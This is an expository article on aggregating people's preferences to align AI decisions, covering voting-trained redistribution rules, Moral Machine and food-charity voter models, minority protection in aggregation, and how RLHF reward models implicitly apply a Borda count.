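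Human referees had trouble finding the rule by intuition. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. These referees paid too little to poorer players who contributed generously, and they were more reluctant than the network to give the richer player a low payout. They could take earlier rounds into account, which the network could not, but they had practised on only a few games, while the network had practised on ten million. The researchers delayed the network's decisions so that players would not favour it for being quick.

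Leaving memory out of the network made its rule easier to inspect, because a chart can show how the payouts depend on what the richer and poorer players contribute without accounting for what anyone did before. It also prevented the system from penalizing players for their past behavior.

### Simulated players as stand-ins

The simulated voters correctly predicted that the learned rule would win overall, but not in which conditions it would do well. They predicted a narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule in all five conditions, while people's support ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. A designer who relied on the simulation alone would have missed the learned rule's defeat under the greatest inequality.

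Imitating people still worked better than assuming that they were rational. Koster and colleagues trained a second rule on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to increase their own earnings. These players voted by the same formula as the imitations, so the comparison tested only the model of play. When endowments were unequal, the second rule paid most of the fund to the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the richer players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. When endowments were equal, the two rules did about equally well, with the rule trained on imitations getting 47.9% of the votes.

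Imitation has its own weakness, because a new rule may lead people into situations that the recorded games never reached. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they need the rule to see how people behave under it. The group may even shift to a different equilibrium under the new rule, as when a telephone becomes worth having once enough other people own one.

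One response, called HCMD-zero, starts with a random rule. The same group plays under two copies of it in turn, and the players vote for the one they preferred. Because chance makes the two games go differently, the votes contain information about what people like. The designers train a new rule on those votes and repeat the process with new players. After about seven cycles, this produced a rule more popular than strong rules designed by researchers. The method doesn't need hand-picked rivals, and its data come from games played under versions of the rule being developed.

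Neither method prevents people from manipulating the training. The voting lottery makes an honest vote the best one for the next four rounds, but Tacchetti and colleagues note that participants who knew their play would shape a lasting rule might play differently to sway it. Fay could similarly exaggerate in her demonstration to the robot.

### What a majority leaves out

A vote doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose Omar, Pia and Sam always contribute everything. Under the libertarian rule Nora does the same, and she ends the round with 16 coins while the others have 6.4 each. Under the liberal egalitarian rule she contributes only 1 coin, and ends with 9.7 coins while the others have 6.7 each. Nora is therefore 6.3 coins worse off under the liberal egalitarian rule, while the other three are each 0.3 coins better off. If each player votes for the rule that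 earns them more, the liberal egalitarian rule wins three to one, even though it leaves the group with 5.4 fewer coins in total.

The richer player was outnumbered in every unequal game. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but argue that it is less acute for redistribution because the disadvantaged also outnumber the advantaged in real income distributions. That is a fair defence of the game, but the experiment never tested what the method would do to a minority that started with less. A system that learned moral choices from votes could easily face such a case. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, as laws often do. Somebody would then have to decide whom to protect and how strongly, because the votes could not determine this.

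With a single player, there would be no dispute over how to divide the fund, since every coin contributed would return 1.6 coins to the same person. Voting based on experience would still be useful, because someone could try two versions of an assistant and keep the better one without anyone else having to accept the choice.

The voters in these experiments were online workers in the UK and the USA, who were paid up to £8 for a game of 20 to 30 minutes. Within the game they were the right people to ask because the rule would apply to them, which is an advantage over hired labellers with no stake in the finished system. But they did not represent any wider public, and they were choosing how to divide endowments that nobody had earned. People may feel differently about money they have worked for.

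Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, observe that anyone who defends democratic alignment by its results must deal with cases where people seem to vote against their own interests. Letting people try both options before they vote should reduce such mistakes. Players can notice free riding within ten rounds, but they would not see a drawback that takes years to appear. The game also left out much of what makes redistribution difficult in an economy. Players could not save, move away or find a better job, and their endowments stayed the same whatever they did.

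Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way to find policies that people might like, with elected representatives deciding whether to adopt them. They reject "AI government" and do not propose to put this rule into practice. In the preprint, they add that researchers keep some control by choosing the rival rules. That is a safeguard, but it also limits what the voters can choose. Tacchetti and colleagues call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. The players were not told which referee was an AI, so it is also unknown whether people would accept such a rule if they knew where it came from.

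### When total return replaces votes

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, again trained a system on simulated players. In their game, a shared pool starts with 200 units. Each round, the system divides resources from the pool among four players, who each decide how much to keep and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units. If everyone keeps about 29% of what they receive, the pool stays full. The system's objective was the total amount the players kept over 40 rounds, rather than their votes.

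Simple rules did badly. When the system divided the pool equally, people took too much, and only 5% of groups kept the pool going to the end. When it gave resources in proportion to what each player had just returned, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return from then on.

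The learned rule kept 65% of games going, just over half of them with all four players active. Players' total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, and more equal. When players returned too little, the system typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then drew them back in with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

Koster and colleagues used this last pattern to write a simpler rule. It divides a fraction *w* of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what people last returned. If *R* is the size of the pool,

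$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The simple rule shares a full pool equally. At 190 units, *w* is about 0.32, and at 180 it is about 0.10, so the rule quickly becomes stricter as the pool shrinks. In a test with new players, total earnings did not differ reliably between the simple rule and the learned one, and the simple rule left people more equal.

The researchers describe the new objective as the group's "actual long-term welfare", but it measures money. Unlike a vote, it reflects the size of gains and losses, so it would favour the libertarian rule in the example where Nora loses 6.3 coins and the others gain 0.3 each. It also ignores who receives the money. If all four players contributed everything, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules would both leave the group with 35.2 coins, so the objective would rank them equally, even though Nora would have 16 coins under the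 first and 8.8 under the second. Adding up coins assumes that a coin is worth the same to everybody.

With this change, the players also no longer choose the objective. The system still uses their behaviour to predict what will happen, but it cannot learn from that behaviour whether they would give up some money for a fairer or clearer rule. A later experiment suggests that they might. Koster and colleagues retrained the system on more data and compared it with their simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Players earned more under the retrained system, but players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

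These ratings are weaker evidence than the votes in the 2022 study, because each group tried only one of the two rules. The instructions also explained how the simple rule worked, while players under the learned rule were told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the simple rule's popularity may therefore have come from the explanation.

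## Models of individual voters in the Moral Machine and a food charity

Koster and colleagues used simulated voters to develop a rule, but real people then played under it and voted. In virtual democracy, decisions are based on votes predicted by models. The designer asks each person to choose between pairs of options, fits a model to that person's choices, and uses the models to vote on every new case. A charity can't poll its volunteers each time a shop calls with spare bread, and there is no time to poll anyone when a car's brakes fail. But people vote only on examples, and the models have to predict their votes in cases they have never seen.

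### A car without brakes

Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, each option kills a different group, and the visitor picks one. A session has 13 such dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. It described each option by 23 features. These are whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of victims of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs, and the total number of victims.

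Their voter model gives each person a weight for every feature. The person's utility for an option is the weighted sum of its features plus random noise, and they choose the option with the higher utility. If β is the person's list of weights, and *x* and *z* are the features of two options, then

$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. The formula behaves much like the logistic one for noisy choice. Noothigattu and colleagues picked the weights that made each person's actual choices most probable.

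Fourteen answers are very few for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with 20 features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that fitted models chose the same winner as the voters' true weights in 74.6% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter, and in 88.2% with 100. They report that later work predicted Moral Machine choices better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so each model also draws on other people's answers. But this also pulls the estimated weights of voters with unusual views towards the average.

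Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out across so many voters, but errors that voters share will not. The visitors chose to come to the website, so even a million of them may not represent the people who will encounter self-driving cars on the road. Their choices were also hypothetical. A visitor who thought a victim's sex or profession should be irrelevant still had to pick a side, and in 14 answers a few arbitrary picks can look like a preference.

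### One model for everybody

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged each weight across all the voters because a car couldn't run 1.3 million models in a split second. In an emergency, the car would use the resulting summary model to score the available options and choose the one with the highest score.

They proved that, once everyone is summarised in this way, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The summary model is noisy, so it produces different rankings with different probabilities. They treat these rankings as votes, so a ranking with a probability of 10% is cast by 10% of the voters. Suppose option *x* scores higher than option *y*. Since the noise is the same for both, any ranking with *x* above *y* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking,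 therefore can't choose *y* without also choosing *x*. Under such a rule, the highest-scoring option always wins or ties. With some rules, the result is also stable, meaning that removing losing options doesn't change which option wins.

These guarantees apply to an imagined electorate whose members all have the same weights and differ only by noise. Real voters have different weights, and averaging them can reverse the majority's choice. For example, suppose two options differ in a single feature, to which three voters give weights of +1, +1 and −3. Two of the three voters prefer the option with more of that feature, but the average weight is −1/3, which favors the other option.

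| | Weight | Chance of choosing the option with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +1 | 84% |
| Voter 2 | +1 | 84% |
| Voter 3 | −3 | 0.1% |
| Average of the three chances | | 56% |
| Summary model | −1/3 | 37% |

Two of the three voters favour the option with the feature, so it would win a vote taken using their individual models. The summary model ranks it lower because the average weight is negative.

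Noisy choices don't separate strength of feeling from consistency, so a designer who defends this result by saying that voter 3 cares three times as much may be wrong. Voter 3 may have only a mild dislike that they apply every time. If a set of weights correctly predicts all of someone's answers, which is easy with 14 answers and 23 weights, doubling the weights fits the answers even better. The size of that person's weights, and so their influence on the average, then depends on how the designer stops the weights from growing.

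Averaging the individual models into one summary model made little difference to the Moral Machine results. On 3,000 test cases, the summary model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure only how closely the summary model matches the individual models, not how well the models represent the people. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen collectively.

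### Voters who knew the work

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers used to choose the recipients by hand, and each handled over 100 donations on busy days. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, largely because dispatchers chose what was convenient. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with the charity for a year to build a system that recommends recipients, which they describe in *WeBuildAI* (2019). The system contains 23 voter models: three for staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors.

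Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two invented recipients, which differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty, recent donations and similar features. Thirteen participants later made 50 to 100 more. Lee and colleagues fitted the same kind of model as in the Moral Machine system. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, say the charity's models predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. When Lee and colleagues tested 14 participants' models on 50 new choices each, however, accuracy averaged 83% and ranged from 56% to 94%. Half of the models reached 90%.

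Participants could also write their own scoring rule by giving points to each feature. These rules were less accurate on average, at 78%, but did much better for some people. The volunteer whose fitted model scored 56% had a written rule that scored 80%. When 15 participants saw both of their models without being told which was which, ten chose the fitted model and five chose the written rule. One shelter director preferred their written rule even though it was right 76% of the time and the fitted model was right 90% of the time. The director thought a policy should come from principles and did not trust their own case-by-case answers.

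The method of asking also affected what people seemed to want. One staff member stressed travel time when choosing between pairs, because the choices brought daily operations to mind, but gave more weight to poverty and income when writing a rule. After comparing the model fitted to their choices with the rule, they kept the model because they thought it was more practical. That would have been enough for a system serving only this person, but the charity still had to combine 23 such models.

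### The Borda count

It did so with the Borda count, in which each model ranks all the available recipients. With *m* recipients, a model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second and so on down to zero for its last. The recipient with the most points wins. Suppose five models rank a pantry, a shelter and a school programme.

| | Pantry | Shelter | School programme |
|---|---|---|---|
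| Three models rank pantry, shelter, school | 2 points each | 1 point each | 0 |
| Two models rank shelter, school, pantry | 0 | 2 points each | 1 point each |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The shelter wins because no model ranks it last, even though three of the five models rank the pantry first. If the school programme were closed that day, the pantry would beat the shelter by three points to two. The Borda count violates the condition in Arrow's theorem that rules out such reversals.

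Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple and works well when the models contain errors. If a model wrongly swaps two neighbours in its ranking, each of their totals changes by one point, whereas if only first places counted, the same mistake at the top would move a whole vote. The Borda count also uses only the order of the options, so multiplying a voter's weights by ten changes nothing, and consistent voters can't gain influence as they can when a designer averages weights. Training a chatbot on many people's comparisons can also amount to a Borda count, even when nobody has chosen one.

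Nearly all the participants who were asked thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and the average of their proposals gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members shared the 46%, so each had more than eight times as many votes as a donor.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality on a scale where 0 means every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means one organisation receives them all.

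| | Dispatchers | Voter models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have lowered inequality further, to 32, so the more equal distribution isn't evidence that the models represented anyone well. The higher poverty rate is better evidence, because all the participants wanted to favour poorer areas. The test was a simulation, so it couldn't show whether volunteers would accept the new routes. In the working tool, a dispatcher sees the top twelve recommendations and makes the final decision. Most participants thought this was important because staff know things the features leave out.

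These voters were much better informed than visitors to a website, and many of them would be affected by the results. But they had volunteered for the study, nearly all were white, and the people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

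### How averaging shrinks a minority

Even if every voter model were perfect and everyone's weights had the same overall size, averaging could leave a minority with too little influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, with no disagreement inside either group. They represented each group's weights as an arrow of length one. If the features of possible options are spread evenly in all directions, the groups disagree about a pair of options more often as the angle between their arrows widens. They disagree half the time at 90 degrees and always at 180 degrees.

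The average arrow lies between the two. If θ is the angle between the groups and the minority's share of the population is α, the angle φ between the average and the majority satisfies

$$\tan \varphi = \frac{\alpha \sin\theta}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cos\theta}$$

and the minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputes. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
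|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority makes up 30% of the group but always wins less than 30% of disputes. It loses the most influence when it disagrees the most, because the two groups' opposing weights cancel and the remainder favours the majority. The minority does even worse under strategic voting, where the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium in which neither group randomises.

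Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose averaging the angles instead. Their angular mean is the arrow that minimizes the sum of squared angles to the voters' arrows, weighted by group size. With two groups, it lies at an angle of αθ from the majority's arrow, so a minority of 30% wins 30% of the disputes in every row of the table. They prove that, with any number of groups, the percentage of pairs on which a group agrees with the system's ranking is at least the group's percentage of the voters, again assuming the features are spread evenly.

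This guarantee is weak for a single voter among many. One voter out of 137 is guaranteed to agree with the system on less than 1% of pairs, while a coin toss would give everyone 50%. Baharav and colleagues tested several rules on models of 137 voters from Moral Machine data and 19 from the charity, each of whom made 45 choices, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues. They repeated the test with only the two features that made the voters' disagreements vary most. The table converts their results into the share of pairs on which the least satisfied voter agrees with the system. The last rule listed, Proportional Sequential Borda, fills the ranking one place at a time and reduces a voter's weight after each winner that voter supported.

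| | Moral Machine, all features | Moral Machine, two features | Charity, all features | Charity, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | 81% | 0.3% | 58% | 10% |
| Angular mean | 81% | 1% | 58% | 15% |
| Borda count | 81% | 3% | 58% | 9% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 81% | 22% | 58% | 30% |

With all the features included, the voters were so similar that the choice of aggregation rule made almost no difference. This helps explain why averaging did so well in the Moral Machine tests, and it means the danger Feffer and colleagues describe was small for these voters. When the voters disagreed sharply, averaging left a voter with almost nothing. The angular mean met its guarantee but did only slightly better for that voter. Giving less weight to voters who had already gotten what they wanted helped far more.

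### Taking turns

The same idea can apply to a series of decisions. If 51% of voters agree about everything and the majority decides each case, the other 49% never get their way. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules that prevent this. Under these rules, if 20% of the voters always agree with each other, they are guaranteed to approve of at least 20% of the decisions. If they agree in only half of the cases, the guarantee falls to 10%.

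They trained a separate model on each country's Moral Machine answers and let these models vote. For comparison, they trained one global model on equal numbers of answers from every country. Where countries disagreed, voting under the proportional rules spread satisfaction among the countries much more evenly than following the global model did.

Taking turns suits a food charity, where an organisation that misses one delivery can receive the next. It is harder to defend for a self-driving car. Two identical accidents could kill different people because it was a different group of voters' turn to get its way, and the victims of the first accident gain nothing from the second. A fixed set of weights, such as the angular mean, at least treats identical cases alike.

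### Several value systems in place of one

Another response is to describe the group as several clusters of people instead of a single average. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) give each cluster its own weights on a shared set of values. They assume that people broadly agree on what it means for an option to serve a value but differ in how much each value matters to them.

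Their method balances two measures. Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their cluster's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree, so it is zero if two clusters always make the same predictions. Giving everyone their own cluster would represent people best, but many clusters would be nearly the same. In the example with weights of +1, +1 and −3, the average shows a group mildly opposed to the feature, while two clusters would show that two people favour it and one opposes it.

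Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on people's choices between train routes. Each traveller can take the route that suits them, so there is no need to reconcile the clusters' preferences. A self-driving car or a food charity has to make one decision for everybody, so it still needs a way to resolve the disagreements that clustering reveals. Noothigattu and colleagues had considered replacing their summary model with a mixture of several models, but left open how to combine those models into a decision.

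### Which options a group would tolerate

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a group could consent to, leaving the final choice among them for later. They give three reasons to rule an option out: too few people approve of it, it disproportionately harms a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

For minorities, they define a right of veto that grows with the size of the group. Suppose there are 100 possible policies and 30% of voters disapprove of one of them. They can block it if they all prefer more than 70 of the other policies to it. A second version takes account of how popular the policy is, and lets the group *S* block it when

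$$\text{share of policies that everyone in } S \text{ prefers} > 1 - \frac{\text{size of } S}{\text{number of voters who approve}}$$

If the other 70% of voters all approve of the policy, the objectors need to prefer more than 57 policies to it. If only 40% of voters approve, 26 policies are enough. In this version, a policy needs the approval of at least half the voters to survive.

Dong and colleagues tried these rules on 137 voter models from the Moral Machine, using 60 sets of 100 randomly generated policies. Under the simple veto, some policies in every set passed with less than majority approval, while under the second version none did. But the Moral Machine voters were again too similar to seriously test the protection of minorities. Each set contained at least one policy that all 137 models approved of, and no policy that passed under plain majority approval could have been blocked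 by a minority using the simple veto. In a similar test with voters on kidney transplants, majority approval let through such a policy in 37 of 60 sets.

The approvals in this test were also simulated. The researchers generated them from the fitted weights, for instance by assuming that each voter accepts a certain share of the policies they like best. Moral Machine visitors had only said which of two deaths was worse. People can answer that without accepting either outcome, so a designer who wants their consent has to ask for it.

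### What people pick and what is right

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to the whole approach. They point out that "values" can mean what people happen to want or what is ethically right, and that observation reveals only what people want. Concluding from people's choices that a decision is right means deriving an "ought" from an "is", like arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. A designer could avoid this by adding the premise that machines ought to follow observed preferences, but they reject that premise because people regularly behave badly, and whole societies have condoned slavery.

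They also note that the Moral Machine left out the victims' race and ethnicity. If it had included them, a car could have learned the voters' prejudices. The designers made this ethical decision before anyone voted. Lee and colleagues similarly hid the recipients' addresses and types, which might have hinted at the race, sex or age of their clients.

A designer can reply that the system doesn't need to find the right answer. People accept the result of an election because they think the procedure was fair, without believing that the winner must be the best candidate. This defence rests on the moral premise that those who live under a rule should have a say in it, but that premise comes from an argument about fairness and not from the votes. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system makes "credible" decisions, and they would use it only when technical solutions and the law had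 failed to settle what the car should do.

The strength of the defence depends on who had a say, and how. At the charity, participants knew what they were building, could compare their models with other people's, and helped to set the voting weights. All of them told Lee and colleagues that including several groups made the system seem fairer. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, but still called the system fair. The defence is weaker for the clients, who had no vote. It is weaker still for the Moral Machine, whose creators built it to study how people judge dilemmas. Its visitors answered questions on a website, and researchers only later counted their answers as votes.

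## One chatbot trained on many people's comparisons

The food charity kept its 23 voter models separate and used each one to cast a vote. Chatbot developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one model to them, as if a single person had made them all. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses voting theory to work out which aggregation rule this method amounts to and where it goes wrong.

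### From comparisons to a chatbot

The developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ is the logistic function. This is the logistic formula for noisy choice, with the consistency *b* included in the scores.

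Training looks for the scores with the lowest total loss. Each comparison adds

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-[r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})]}\right)$$

to the total, which comes to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

In the last stage, the developer trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. If this works perfectly, the chatbot gives answer *y* with a probability proportional to

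$$p_0(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

where *p*₀ is the answer's probability in the original model and *k* sets how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

The formula uses only one set of scores for all annotators. If 60% of them choose one answer and 40% the other, the reward model represents them as one person who wavers, even if they are two groups, each certain of its choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicting values as errors about a shared truth. That is reasonable when annotators are checking a sum, but not when they disagree about what makes an answer good.

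### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model fitted this way ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

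The proof takes three steps. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. If the model predicts that *y* will win more often than it really does, lowering *y*'s score reduces the loss, and if it predicts too few wins, raising the score does. At the lowest loss, neither change can help, so for every answer the predicted wins add up to the actual ones:

$$\sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z} P(y, z)$$

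If we count each answer as winning half the time against itself, both sums run over the same list of answers for every *y*. The left-hand side then depends on *y* only through *y*'s score, and increases with that score. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when its average share of wins is higher.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its opinion of a poem, and it can give a blunt, tactful or evasive answer. From best to worst, 60% of the annotators rank these blunt, tactful, evasive, and the other 40% rank them tactful, evasive, blunt. Their comparisons always match these rankings. The best-fitting scores are 0.31 for tactful, 0 for blunt and −1.24 for evasive.

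| | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer blunt to tactful | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer blunt to evasive | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer tactful to evasive | 100% | 82% |
| Average for blunt | 60% | 60% |
| Average for tactful | 70% | 70% |
| Average for evasive | 20% | 20% |

The scores match all three averages and none of the individual comparisons. They put tactful ahead of blunt, although most annotators prefer blunt.

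Training the chatbot then magnifies the small lead. If the original model gave the three answers equally often, the trained chatbot would give the tactful answer 51% of the time with a *k* of 1 and 95% with a *k* of 10.

Small decisions about the data can change which answer wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the minority's choices as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so the blunt answer comes first. The developer can also change the result by generating more answers of one kind. With four slightly different versions of the blunt answer in the comparisons, each would average 54% and the tactful answer 52%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. One repair is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer still has to decide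 which answers count as similar.

### Students who need financial aid

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money to attend college.

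To put numbers on the example, suppose that 80% of the students prefer other content by 1 point of benefit, while the remaining 20% prefer the aid information by 10 points. Including the aid information changes the average benefit by

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

so the students as a group are better off with it. But if everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the aid information loses 80% of its comparisons. The reward model scores it 1.39 points lower than the other content, and would do the same if the low-income students gained 100 points or only 1.

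Income here is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Hidden context can also vary within one person, who may judge answers differently from day to day, or sometimes by politeness and sometimes by accuracy. A chatbot with a single user therefore has some of the same trouble, but a student who needs aid can tell their own chatbot to include it.

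Even with hidden context, the scores rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average opinion follow the same random pattern for every answer and the pattern isn't too unusual. The student example breaks this condition because opinions about the aid information vary far more than opinions about the other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when, for every pair of answers, most people prefer the one with the higher average utility.

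### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores with a probability for each. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something hidden is affecting people's choices.

They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward models received no information about which criterion applied. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious model in the last row scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range.

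| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range of scores didn't help until the researchers used it cautiously, but it did reveal the hidden context. In one version of the method, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

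The disagreement in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence about people with different values. The same caution, applied to a group, would give a near-veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. That would help the low-income students, but it would also help a small group that strongly objected to any mention of a topic. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

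### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Fitting scores to the same data better can't solve the problem in general. Suppose the students choose noisily, with a *b* of 1 per point of benefit. The well-off students then pick the other content 73% of the time, and the low-income students almost never do, so the other content wins 58.5% of all comparisons. It would win just as often in a second population where every student preferred it by 0.34 points. Including the aid information would raise the average benefit by 1.2 points in the first population and lower it by 0.34 in the second, but a developer who has only one anonymous choice from each student can't tell which population made the choices.

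The developer could estimate one person's utilities from many of that person's comparisons, although the zero point would remain unknown and stronger preferences would look the same as more consistent choices. Pooling comparisons from different people destroys the information needed for this estimate because nobody can tell which choices came from the same person.

Linking even two choices from the same person helps a great deal. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may feel strongly each way. A developer can tell which by asking everyone two closely related questions, because indifferent people will give matching answers about half the time, while people with strong views will almost always do so. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover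 the full range of preferences in a population. One comparison is enough if people also say whether their preference is strong.

They also prove that one ordinary comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. This seems to contradict the student example, but they define each person's utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features and give everyone's list of weights the same overall size. A student who cares little about aid must therefore care more about something else, and the developer can find out what by asking about every kind of difference between answers. This makes utilities comparable between people by assuming that everyone has the same total amount of concern to distribute.

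Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that these choices, unlike choices between two answers, can reveal whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. If adding an answer to the list mostly takes votes from one other answer, the same people probably like both.

Developers could also record how long people take to choose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it crosses a threshold. The more the options differ in utility, the sooner this happens. In the student example with a *b* of 1, the low-income students would decide more than four times as fast as the others. Echenique and colleagues give quick choices more weight and prove that the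 result approaches the true average preference, even with one anonymous choice per person. They tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. It did about as well as a version given the threshold in advance, while a method using only choices kept a fixed error.

This method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which amounts to giving everyone the same *b*. It would treat a person who likes to think things over as someone who has only weak preferences. Chatbot answers also take time to read, and the standard datasets don't record response times.

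### How much the group can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by what they call distortion. For a given population, it is the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves. A method's distortion is the worst such ratio over all populations, with utilities running from 0 to 1 and unlimited comparisons. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

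$$\frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-b}}{1 - e^{-b}}$$

when there are many possible answers. A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. The distortion of the Borda count is at most the square of the limit, and for large *b* it is at least about *b*. In the table, these results become the share of the best possible average utility that each method is sure to achieve.

| Consistency *b* | Nash learning | Borda count |
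|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | at least 85% |
| 5 | 39% | at least 16% |
| 10 | 20% | at least 4% |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent. Someone who picks the better answer 60% of the time reveals that the difference between the answers is small, but someone who always picks it makes the same choice whether the difference is huge or trivial.

The proof uses a population much like the students, with all their points divided by 10, so that the aid information is worth 1 to the low-income students and the other content is worth 0.1 to the rest. With a *b* of 5, the two answers each win almost exactly half of their comparisons. The proof then adds many more answers that are just like the other content. Every comparison splits almost evenly, so no method can pick out the aid information, although its average utility is 0.2 and that of every other answer is 0.08. A method that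 chooses at random will nearly always miss the aid information and get 2.5 times less utility than it could have.

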